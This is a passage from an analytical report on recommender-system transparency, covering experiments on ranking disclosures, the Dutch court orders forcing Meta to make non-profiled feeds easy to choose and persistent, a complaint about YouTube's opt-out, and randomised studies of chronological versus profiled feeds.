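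People can approve of transparency when an interviewer brings it up and still not want to read about ranking. Haque, Islam and Mikalef interviewed Facebook users for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) and found that they mostly wanted an explanation when they came across unfamiliar content, and that they wanted it short and free of technical language. A standing document in the terms and conditions is poorly suited to answering a question about one unfamiliar post.

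### Explanations of a single recommendation

Several platforms explain individual recommendations with a feature usually called "Why am I seeing this?". In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) gave 120 participants descriptions of such explanations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and asked them to rate each for clarity, trust and usefulness. People who already understood algorithms gave higher ratings, and this prior understanding mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms were telling them everything.

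*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) supports the doubters. It compared TikTok's explanations with what automated accounts had actually done on the platform. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to that account with "You commented on similar videos". Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, were so general that TikTok always included them. An ordinary user would struggle to catch the error about comments, since few people can remember what they have commented on over several months. Asking users only whether an explanation is clear or satisfying would not reveal it.

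Even an accurate list of inputs can mislead. *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* (Pershan and McCrosky, 2023) gives the example of an advertising system whose only data about users is their hair length. If short-haired people click on an advertisement more often, the system will show it mostly to them, and so mostly to men, without any data on gender. A truthful explanation would list hair length, but a user who understood it would still not learn that the advertisement was in effect targeted by gender. Real platforms hold far richer data, so there are many more such hidden patterns, and the company may not know about them either.

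### Changed opinions and changed choices

The largest test of a ranking notice found no effect on what people chose. *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 8,009 people, run for the British government in February and March 2023. Participants said what they wanted from a pair of headphones and how much they would pay, then picked a pair from a mock shop with 432 products. The researchers scored every product against each participant's stated preferences to identify that person's one best match.

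Two groups saw the same ranking, designed to put good matches first, but one group also saw a banner explaining that the order reflected the preferences they had just stated. In the group with the banner, 20% chose their best match, compared with 19% in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Changing the ranking had a much larger effect. Only 7% chose their best match when the shop used an order designed to raise its revenue, and fewer than 3% did when the order was random.

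Opinions did move. Before anyone explained the ranking, 73% of participants called the site trustworthy whichever order they had seen, and between 76% and 78% called it transparent. People in the shop designed to make them overspend had noticed nothing wrong. The researchers then described each ranking to the people who had used it:

| Ranking | Called it fair | Called it trustworthy | Felt uncomfortable |
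|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the shopper's wishes | 73% | 69% | 20% |
| Designed to raise revenue | 62% | 59% | 24% |
| Based on household income | 57% | 57% | 28% |

This trial is often the best evidence available, but it has a major gap. The banner appeared only on the ranking that already served shoppers, where a warning had little to correct. No group learned, before choosing headphones, that the shop had ranked them to raise its revenue. That disclosure might well have changed purchases. Participants were also spending imaginary money on fictitious brands, so they had less reason than real shoppers to pay attention.

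A label on individual products did change choices in the same trial. In the revenue-driven shop, 38% of people chose one of the products in first, second or fifth place. When those three carried a "sponsored" label, 30% did. But people in the labelled shop were no more likely to find their best match, and they overspent by nearly the same amount (£7.71 on average, against £7.79 without the label).

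An older European experiment found a much larger, though odd, effect. In *The impact of online platform transparency of information on consumers' choices* (2020), Veltri, Lupiáñez-Villanueva and colleagues had 1,600 people in Germany, Poland, Spain and the UK choose repeatedly between two restaurants in a search listing. Telling people that popularity determined the ranking raised the odds of choosing a restaurant by 115%. The paper reports this as a rise in probability, but it comes from an odds ratio of 2.15. For two otherwise equally attractive restaurants, that would raise the chance of picking one from 50% to about 68%. Being first in the list raised the odds by 47%, and telling people that the order was alphabetical had no effect.

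This is probably because people took "ranked by popularity" as praise for the restaurant, as Veltri and colleagues suggest. The experiment shows that a ranking notice can change what people do without making them more critical of the ranking, and why a platform might like some disclosures. The European Commission used the research to prepare its "New Deal for Consumers", the reform behind the marketplace rules that the Danish authority later tested.

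Participants' own accounts of the experiments were more favorable to the notices. At least two in three said they remembered the information, but only about half of those could pick it from a list. Of the people who could, 70% or more said it had been important in their decision and had made them trust the site more. If researchers had asked only about importance and trust, the notices would have looked very successful.

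On a real platform, a message can have the opposite of its intended effect. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video service that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo argues that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, which ordinary use had not, and that the recommender learned from the new data and changed what it showed people afterwards. The reminder didn't explain how the service ranked videos, so the result doesn't carry over directly to disclosure, but it is a good reason to measure what people do both while a notice is shown and after it is removed.

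Knowing more about algorithms might also make people give up trying to counter their effects. *When knowing more means doing less*, a survey of young American adults, found that those who knew more about social media algorithms worried more about misinformation and filter bubbles but were less likely to correct misinformation or engage with opposing views. The survey can't establish whether the knowledge or the inaction came first, and resignation is only one possible explanation. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that informed users will act on what they know.

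### What other disclosure laws have achieved

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure mostly fails, in fields from mortgages to medical consent. People face too many disclosures to read, often lack the background to use them, and frequently don't want to make the decisions the disclosures are meant to inform. Lawmakers keep requiring them because they cost the public budget little and offend few people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording would solve the problem, since a short text about a complicated matter has to leave out much of what is important.

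Fung, Graham and Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They think disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make, and when the company can see customers responding and has a reason to react. The company's reaction matters because customers who switch can push it to improve the product even for people who never read the disclosure.

The favourite example is the restaurant hygiene grade. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants cards marked A, B or C to display at the entrance. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose and diners became more sensitive to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

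Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the last of those numbers with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and cast doubt on it. They found the same apparent effect in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Ho had already shown in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which gave diners little help in choosing between them. The evidence that diners in Los Angeles reacted to the cards is stronger than the evidence that the cards prevented hospital admissions.

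Hygiene grades are still about as favourable a case as disclosure gets, and feed explanations do badly beside them:

| Condition | Hygiene grade | Explanation of a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One letter | A text, often with a separate entry for each part of the service |
| Comparable | Same scale for every restaurant in the county | Each company chooses its own terms and level of detail |
| Present at the moment of choice | On display at the entrance | Rarely beside the item: 9% of the recommendation cues that Guo and Wei counted |
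| Real alternatives | Another restaurant nearby | Depends on the country and the size of the service |

Some of these failures come from how the laws were drafted. Regulators could require a standard format, and the EU's longer experience with marketplaces suggests that leaving the format to companies doesn't work. Nolteernsting (2025) notes in *The European Regulatory Framework of Ranking Transparency on Platform Markets* that the Commission itself considers the information on platforms insufficient.

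Timing is a harder problem. A diner picks a restaurant once in an evening, with the grade card in view, but someone scrolling through a feed makes no single decision that an explanation could inform, except perhaps to open the app, which for many people is a habit. The Russian notice that a recommender is in use comes closest to appearing at the right time. But almost every large service uses one, so the notice gives users no more basis for choosing than a diner would have if every restaurant had an A.

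WIK's *Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content*, a survey of 3,252 people in Germany aged 16 to 90, found that some users didn't know certain settings existed, while others used them routinely. Many stopped partway through changing a setting if they expected far-reaching consequences. Yet only 9% of all the cues in Guo and Wei's count explained how widely or for how long a choice would apply. Platforms could add that information cheaply, but whether it would keep more people from giving up is untested.

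Users who want to keep a topic out of their feeds may have to keep using the controls. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, tested TikTok's controls with accounts that tried to get rid of a topic. Marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok had placed the option where users were unlikely to look for it. Once the accounts stopped marking videos, the unwanted topic came back and dominated many of their feeds.

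## The switch that turns profiling off: design, court orders and use

A user who reads how a feed works and dislikes it can act on that only if another feed is available. On the largest services in the EU, turning profiling off provides one. How useful the switch is depends on where the company puts it, how long the choice lasts and what else stops working when profiling is off. The law covers these details only briefly, and a Dutch court case about Facebook and Instagram has shown how much room for interpretation it leaves.

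### What the law asks of the switch

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large services to offer an option that isn't based on profiling for each recommender system they run. One app can contain several. Instagram, for example, ranks its home feed, its short videos (Reels) and the comments under a post separately. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, with a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking happens. Article 25 bans dark patterns, meaning interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

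None of these articles explicitly requires that the choice survive closing the app, or that users be able to make the non-profiled feed their default. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Complaint against Meta Platforms*, which four organisations filed with the Irish regulator in April 2025, concedes this about defaults but argues that the right to set one follows from a reasonable reading of Articles 25 and 27(3) together. The European Commission could have settled the matter, since Article 25 empowers it to issue guidelines on practices such as asking users again for a choice they have already made. But the Commission had still not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), according to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, a 2026 analysis of the Dutch case.

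China's Article 17 gives users control over interest tags as well as an off-switch, so a user could remove a tag for weight loss, for example, and keep the rest of a profiled feed. The article doesn't specify where on the screen the switch must be or what happens when the user reopens the app, though a switch that turned itself back on would be hard to reconcile with the provider's duty to stop recommendation at once when a user switches it off.

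### Facebook and Instagram before the ruling

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court in September 2025. Its summary of the summons, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025) ("Extract for the central register of collective actions"), dates the chronological option on both platforms to March 2022, about 17 months before the DSA's duties applied to Meta. The Irish complaint, which Bits of Freedom also signed, describes the chronological feeds as Meta's response to the DSA in the summer of 2023. If the earlier date is right, the law did not create the main chronological feeds, although Meta may have added them in anticipation of it.

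The profiled feed remained the default, and the summons describes the chronological alternative as hard to find. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign that it opened a menu. The iPhone app had a small "v" beside the words "For you". On Facebook, users had to open a separate menu. Users lost the chronological feed whenever they closed the app, and they had to return to the profiled feed to open their direct messages or activity overview. If they sorted the comments under one post by date, the next post's comments were back in profiled order.

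Meta had a commercial reason to leave things that way. Bits of Freedom (2025) said after the ruling that the company benefits from steering people towards the feed where it can show the most advertisements based on their interests and behaviour. The organisations behind the Irish complaint inspected the apps in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. They found one slight change between the last two inspections. Facebook had moved its "Feeds" box from the bottom of the menu page to the top.

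### The October 2025 ruling and "choice fatigue"

Bits of Freedom used summary proceedings, a fast procedure that leads to provisional orders, because the Netherlands was about to hold parliamentary elections on 29 October. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October. According to CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, the judge assessed the apps screen by screen:

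| Screen | Route to the non-profiled version | Direct and easy enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Menu at "For you" | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Menu behind the logo | **No** |
| Instagram comments | Menu at "For you" | Yes |
| Instagram Reels | Behind a label, or visible only after swiping | **No** |
| Facebook home | Separate menu page | **No** |
| Facebook comments | Menu at "Most relevant" | Yes |
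| Facebook Reels | None; Meta offered no non-profiled version | **No** |

Meta pointed to a search page as the alternative to Facebook's Reels feed, but the judge did not accept that a search page could replace a recommender.

The judge's more important finding was that the resets infringed users' autonomy and were contrary to Article 25. In the reasoning Fabbri quotes, choosing a non-profiled feed is a deliberate act, but moving from the home feed to Reels or closing the app is not a deliberate decision to undo that choice. An app that then restores the profiled feed is therefore overriding the user. The judge also reasoned that having to choose "again and again" does not fit the wording of Article 27(3) and causes "choice fatigue", in which people tire of repeating themselves and end up with the feed the company prefers.

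Much of this depends on what "preferred option" means. If it means a lasting preference, an app that resets it every time has not really let the user select anything. If it means only the view someone wants at the moment, a menu available on every visit might be enough, because the user can change the feed "at any time". The judge's broader reading fits the DSA's aim of giving users control, and it is hard to call a setting preferred if it disappears overnight. Still, the text does not rule out the narrower reading, and the Supreme Court or the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with the judge.

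The judge gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persistent and to make the control easy to reach on the screens where it was not. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The judge refused other requests, including labels marking screens as "Profiled", pop-ups, and more disclosure about parameters. Bits of Freedom had complained that Meta did not explain the relative importance of its parameters or the reasons for it, both of which Article 27 requires. The ruling therefore changed the product but not Meta's explanation of its parameters. The case also did not depend on anything Meta had been forced to disclose, since anyone with a phone could see the menus and the resets.

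### From the order to the apps

Meta told the District Court that it could not comply in two weeks because the changes were radical and would take six to twelve months. It also argued that any orders should lapse after the elections. Fabbri points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to comply, since the elections were less than a month away.

By late October, Meta was asking the appeal court only for a delay until 31 January 2026. It argued that the changes affected the core of both systems, had to meet privacy and security rules and pass testing, and needed approval from Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom replied that a temporary fix would be quicker. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with Meta on this point, finding it plausible that a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*, 2025). It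 suspended the orders until 31 December 2025. Dutch users therefore still had the old design during the election campaign, even though the election was the reason for the urgency.

Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling. That was about half the shortest time it had first said it needed, but nearly seven times the two weeks that Bits of Freedom had called feasible.

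Bits of Freedom's *Finally, the ability to choose on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that most Dutch users could choose between Meta's selection and a chronological feed of posts from the people and organisations they follow, and that their choice now persisted. In January the organisation thought Meta had made "most of the required changes", according to its *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026). For the home feeds, the change was that people could easily find the chronological feed and keep it. The feed itself already existed, though the headline of Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) could suggest otherwise.

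About 4% of users did not get the new design in January. Meta said they would have to wait until mid-March because of bugs and other technical problems. According to the summons, Facebook has about 9.9 million Dutch users and Instagram about 8.2 million, so 4% would be roughly 400,000 and 330,000 people respectively, with some overlap. In its *Judgment* (2026) of 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal called this a small percentage but a significant number of people, and gave Meta no more time.

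The March ruling confirmed the orders but did not re-examine whether Meta had broken the DSA. Meta had withdrawn its more fundamental objections shortly before the hearing, but made clear that it still disagreed and would argue the point in full proceedings. The finding that Meta broke the law therefore still rests on one provisional judgment. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, overstates the ruling when it says the appeal court upheld the lower court's assessment of the feeds.

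The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, partly because Meta would have reached the old limit quickly. At €100,000 a day from 1 January, the penalty would have reached €5 million on 19 February, and Meta would then have had no further financial reason under the order to finish the required changes. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta won a smaller point about the "v" on Instagram. Bits of Freedom considered it too obscure, but the court accepted that it is a common symbol for a drop-down menu and that users can understand it.

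The court did not decide whether Meta may remove useful functions from the non-profiled feed. Bits of Freedom had raised the issue but made no legal claim based on it. The Dutch orders therefore would not clearly prevent a company from making the switch prominent and persistent but the non-profiled feed unpleasant to use.

Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May 2026 that Meta had then gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. That court checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, without reassessing the facts, and does not appear to have ruled yet. In late August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") reported that Meta now seemed to comply with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time.

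That conclusion took months of repeated testing. Two months after many users had received the new design, at least 4% still had the old one. Meta also often shows different groups different versions of a screen to see which works best. Testers who saw an unexpected screen could not tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order. They could presumably have found out much faster from Meta's internal records.

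Meta objects more broadly that the European Commission and other EU-level regulators should decide such matters, not national courts. A practical argument for this is that Meta might have to build a different menu for each member state if judges read "directly and easily accessible" differently. Fabbri considers Meta's objection legally unsound because private lawsuits are one way to enforce the DSA. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the judge had interpreted existing EU rules and had not set a stricter national standard. If that is right, Meta should offer the same design throughout the EU. Meta says it is "confident in our compliance with the DSA", according to PYMNTS.

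### What a comparison with Dutch users could show

The orders protect only users in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Fabbri writes that if Meta wins in the Supreme Court, it could bring back the version used in the rest of the EU, which suggests that Meta had not extended the Dutch changes to other countries. The DSA gives users outside the EU no right to a feed without profiling. Meta's *User Control* page, updated in March 2026, states that the controls vary by region and device, so users in Brazil and Belgium may have different options for reasons unrelated to any court.

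The DSA applies in both the Netherlands and its neighbours, so researchers could estimate the effect of the new Dutch design by comparing Dutch and Belgian users before and after January 2026. In an invented example, 2% of sessions in each country use the non-profiled feed in December, and by March the share is 6% in the Netherlands and 3% in Belgium. The estimated effect is the Dutch change minus the Belgian change, or (6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3 percentage points. Subtracting the Belgian change removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new version of the app.

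Such a comparison would hold disclosure roughly constant, because the court did not require Meta to change its explanation of the ranking. A better explanation would therefore be an unlikely cause of any rise in Dutch use. Publicity is a bigger problem, because Dutch users heard about the court case and Bits of Freedom published a video showing how to change the feed. Some may have switched because of the news coverage, and their use might fade as the coverage does. The comparison also could not separate the effect of making the choice persist from the effect of making the control more visible, since Meta introduced both changes at once.

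The 4% of users who waited until spring would be a poor comparison group within the Netherlands unless Meta chose them at random. Meta told the court that technical problems were causing the delay. These users may have had older phones or unusual accounts, and so may have used the apps differently anyway.

### The complaint about YouTube

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, tested YouTube's switch in February 2026. According to its *Complaint against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), users who want recommendations without profiling have to turn off YouTube History, the list of videos they have watched. This takes at least five steps on the web and seven in the Android app. The control is hard to recognise as an off-switch because none of the screens mentions that a non-profiled recommender exists. One screen warns that the change may limit "more personalised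 experiences across Google services".

Users who get through these steps find a blank home page with a button that turns history back on in two clicks. Recommendations still appear beside a video that is playing, and EDRi presumes they are not based on profiling. It argues that YouTube could fill the home page in the same way, for example with that day's most-watched videos. EDRi cites LinkedIn as a model. At the time, LinkedIn let users choose between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first" at the top of the feed and remembered their choice.

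Google could answer that a service with no record of what someone has watched cannot use their viewing history to profile them. This arguably protects privacy better than a switch that changes the feed while the company keeps collecting the data. That would be a good reason to offer the history setting, but it would not explain why people who want to keep a list of their old videos must accept recommendations based on it, or why the home page has to be empty.

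EDRi submitted the complaint to the Belgian Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications in March 2026 and proposed asking the European Commission to examine the matter. It isn't clear whether either body has acted on it. The complaint relies on the Amsterdam ruling, but Dutch judges have not considered YouTube. YouTube's blank home page also raises a different legal question from Meta's resets, namely whether an empty page can count as a non-profiled option for the home page's recommender.

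### How many people use the switch

Figures on how many people use non-profiled feeds are hard to find, and the available figures measure something else. Neither of the two appeal rulings includes a usage figure, and EDRi's complaint describes what users have to do but not how many do it.

In the six-country survey, 20% of people said they would opt out, but they were stating an intention and did not have to find the control first. The figure is much lower for a different control, Instagram's break reminder, which users have to turn on themselves. The jury in a trial in Oakland, California, heard about the reminder, which two in every thousand teenagers used (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Teenagers may have had little interest in being told to stop scrolling, so the 0.2% is not an estimate of how many people want a chronological feed. For Chinese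 apps, the 2021 figure in The Diplomat is a prediction, not a count.

The Commission also seems to have lacked good figures on how often people turn profiling off. In August 2025, two years after the duty began to apply to the first very large services, its DSA enforcement team invited bids for a study that would model how people use recommender systems. According to Fabbri, who quotes the tender, the team wanted to know how often people use the available controls, including the off-switch. The Commission may already have had some data from individual companies, but it would have had little reason to ask for this if it had a reliable count for each platform. Lacking such counts, it could hardly judge whether a given design was working.

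Any published figure would also need a careful definition, particularly for an app that resets. In another invented example, 1,000 people use an app equally often, and 100 of them want the chronological feed. If the app remembers their choice, 10% of all sessions will be chronological. If it resets, and those 100 people switch back only three times in ten, the share is 3%, even though just as many people want the chronological feed. The company could then truthfully report either that 10% of its users had used the switch that month or that 97% of sessions took place in the profiled feed.

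If take-up turns out to be low, companies can argue that most people like the profiled feed. The German and six-country surveys give that argument some support, since most respondents accepted personalisation or did not say they would opt out. A chronological feed also shows only posts from accounts the user already follows, so it offers little to someone who follows a few friends who rarely post.

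Low use of the old Facebook or Instagram switch would be weak evidence of what people prefer, since many users would not have found it and the apps kept undoing the choice of those who did. YouTube users who turn profiling back on after seeing a blank page might still have liked a non-profiled selection of popular videos.

The companies' own behaviour suggests that design matters. At the Oakland trial, a former Meta data scientist testified that the company had rejected a proposal to turn the break reminder on by default because of the effect on its core metrics. This suggests that Meta expected many teenagers to leave the reminder on. Similarly, the Russian companies that lobbied against an off-switch probably expected people to use it. Both examples are indirect evidence, and companies can misjudge their users.

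The new Dutch design allows a better test, because a return to the profiled feed is now normally the user's choice. Before 2026 the app switched back automatically, so a count of returns would not have measured satisfaction. If most Dutch users who try the chronological feed switch back within a few days, that would be good evidence that they prefer the profiled one. If most of them stay but few people ever try it, the default probably explains much of the low use, since Dutch users still start with the profiled feed and have to know that they want something else. Meta could count both groups from its own records.

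## What happens when people get a different feed

Even an easy-to-find switch matters only if the feed it turns on affects people differently from the usual one. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to different feeds and comparing the groups afterwards. Random assignment means that later differences between large groups probably come from the feeds and not from the kind of person who prefers each one. None of the experiments tested a switch that European or Chinese law requires. Most took place in the United States and compared a platform's usual ranking with a chronological feed, which is only one kind of non-profiled feed.

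### Who got which feed

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US presidential election, while a control group kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton University's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023). Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors but had no right to approve the paper before publication.

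*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, X's users could choose between a profiled feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The results cover 4,965 active American users. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the profiled feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning profiling on as well as turning it off.

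Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers could write every ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how 2,000 American users each spent eight weeks around the 2024 election on one of three feeds. One was chronological, one imitated the engagement-based ranking of X and Meta's platforms, and one gave less space to toxic posts and very frequent posters.

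*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Alibaba's recommender stopped using personal data for a randomly chosen group, which is close to one of the two off-switch designs that China's Provisions allow.

### Time spent

Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active there. This supports the fear that Yandex and VK expressed when they lobbied against a Russian off-switch. But some of that time went to competitors. Over the whole study, people in the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok (2.19 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (5.63 hours), according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. Someone who turns profiling off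 in one app may scroll more in another where it is still on.

The effect on X was much weaker. Among people who had been using the profiled feed, 80.5% of those who kept it and 78.9% of those who had to switch to the chronological feed said they used X at least as much as before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

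Measurement probably explains part of the disagreement. Gauthier and colleagues asked people to report their own use, and someone who spends ten minutes less a day on an app may not notice. Differences between the platforms may matter too, since someone who follows hundreds of busy accounts on X is unlikely to run out of new posts in a chronological feed.

### What people saw

Facebook's chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but also more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. The newsletter says untrustworthy content rose because a chronological feed lacks Meta's ranking, which pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation.

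*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) challenged that finding. It pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking after the election to push down false claims of voter fraud. The control group had therefore not been using Facebook's normal feed for much of the study, and the original paper had not reported the changes. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from early November 2020 until March 2021.

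The original researchers replied that their results applied to the ranking Facebook used at the time and that their overall conclusions still stood. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, recalled that the researchers had not discussed the measures widely, according to Courthouse News.

Facebook's normal ranking probably did hide some unreliable material that a chronological feed would have shown, even after allowing for the emergency changes. The untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the usual feed than in the chronological one, so if the chronological share is set at 100, the usual feed's share was 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them. That is still 22% below the chronological feed. The changes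 overlapped with only a little over half of the study, so the remaining gap could be larger. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

Both teams could count only sources that someone had already flagged or rated. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) criticizes another study of the same election period for this limitation. It cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of everything fact-checkers flagged. If unflagged posts spread differently from flagged ones, the effect of a chronological feed on misinformation could be larger or smaller than either team measured.

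The comparison on X was more direct. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts each of them would see under both settings. Gauthier and colleagues then used a language model to classify the posts:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Profiled feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
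| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The largest change is in news. A user who turned profiling off saw more than twice as many posts from news outlets. The tilt towards conservative content is smaller and seems to have begun before Elon Musk took over. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which examined Twitter before it became X, found that right-leaning accounts appeared in the engagement-based feed more often than their follower counts would predict, and left-leaning accounts less often.

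Turning profiling off therefore reduced political content on X and increased it on Facebook. Bluesky's results resemble X's. Its engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Results probably differ between platforms because companies choose different goals for their rankings and change them over time, while a chronological feed depends mostly on whom the user follows. A law that requires a non-profiled feed therefore can't guarantee any particular change in content, even if everyone uses that feed.

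No audit appears to have compared the content of profiled and non-profiled feeds in the EU. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of the audit reports that platforms publish under the DSA, shows that TikTok's auditor, KPMG, could not even establish that choosing the options had changed the recommender as it should throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made. The non-profiled option may still have worked as intended.

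Outside researchers could test the effect of turning profiling off by comparing pairs of similar accounts, with profiling off on one of each pair. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used paired TikTok accounts that differed in age but had the same interest, gender and location. The minors' accounts received less commercial content than the adults', but that content was still closely tailored to their profiles. Much of it came from influencers and brands, whose posts fall outside the DSA's definition of an advertisement. Researchers would have to repeat the profiling test regularly, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results about TikTok's feed were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date.

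### Purchases

Sun and colleagues found that Alibaba's customers clicked on far fewer recommended products when the recommender could not use their personal data. Customers also browsed less, and the value of sales fell sharply. Recommendations became concentrated on fewer products. The losses were greatest for niche merchants and for customers who would benefit most from online shopping.

This is the expected result if a recommender with no data about a shopper falls back on items that sell well to everybody. A customer looking for left-handed scissors, for example, sees the same popular phone cases as everyone else, and the firm that makes the scissors loses a sale. The experiment is good evidence that profiling helps shoppers find things, at least in a very large shop. It is weaker evidence about whether shoppers are better off, because a customer who buys less may have missed a useful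 product or avoided an impulse purchase. Sellers also had little reason to adapt to an experiment, but a permanent change might lead them to improve their product titles or rely more on search.

Removing profiling does not always concentrate attention in this way. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a chronological feed for every user of a social network. In the model, users' retweets became more evenly spread across the accounts they already followed. A chronological feed draws on the accounts each user has chosen to follow, and a shop has no such list. If YouTube filled its blank home page with the day's most-watched videos, as EDRi suggested, the result might look more like Alibaba's.

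### Attitudes

Guess and colleagues found that three months with a chronological feed did not significantly change Facebook and Instagram users' polarisation, political knowledge or other main political attitudes. Meta presented this and related studies as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Talia Stroud, one of the project's two academic leaders, told the Wall Street Journal that this was "not the statement we would make", Platformer reports. The other, Joshua Tucker, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that a two-year experiment, or one outside an election campaign, might have given a different answer.

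The experiment on X suggests another reason for the lack of an effect. The table gives changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 55th place, counting up from the lowest.

| Outcome | Profiling turned on | Profiling turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
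| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Turning profiling on made people's views on current issues somewhat more conservative, but turning it off did not move them back. If the effects were symmetric, the right-hand column would show values of similar size with the opposite sign. The test of turning profiling off included 3,759 people and the test of turning it on only 1,206, so a small sample does not explain the difference. The conservative shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents.

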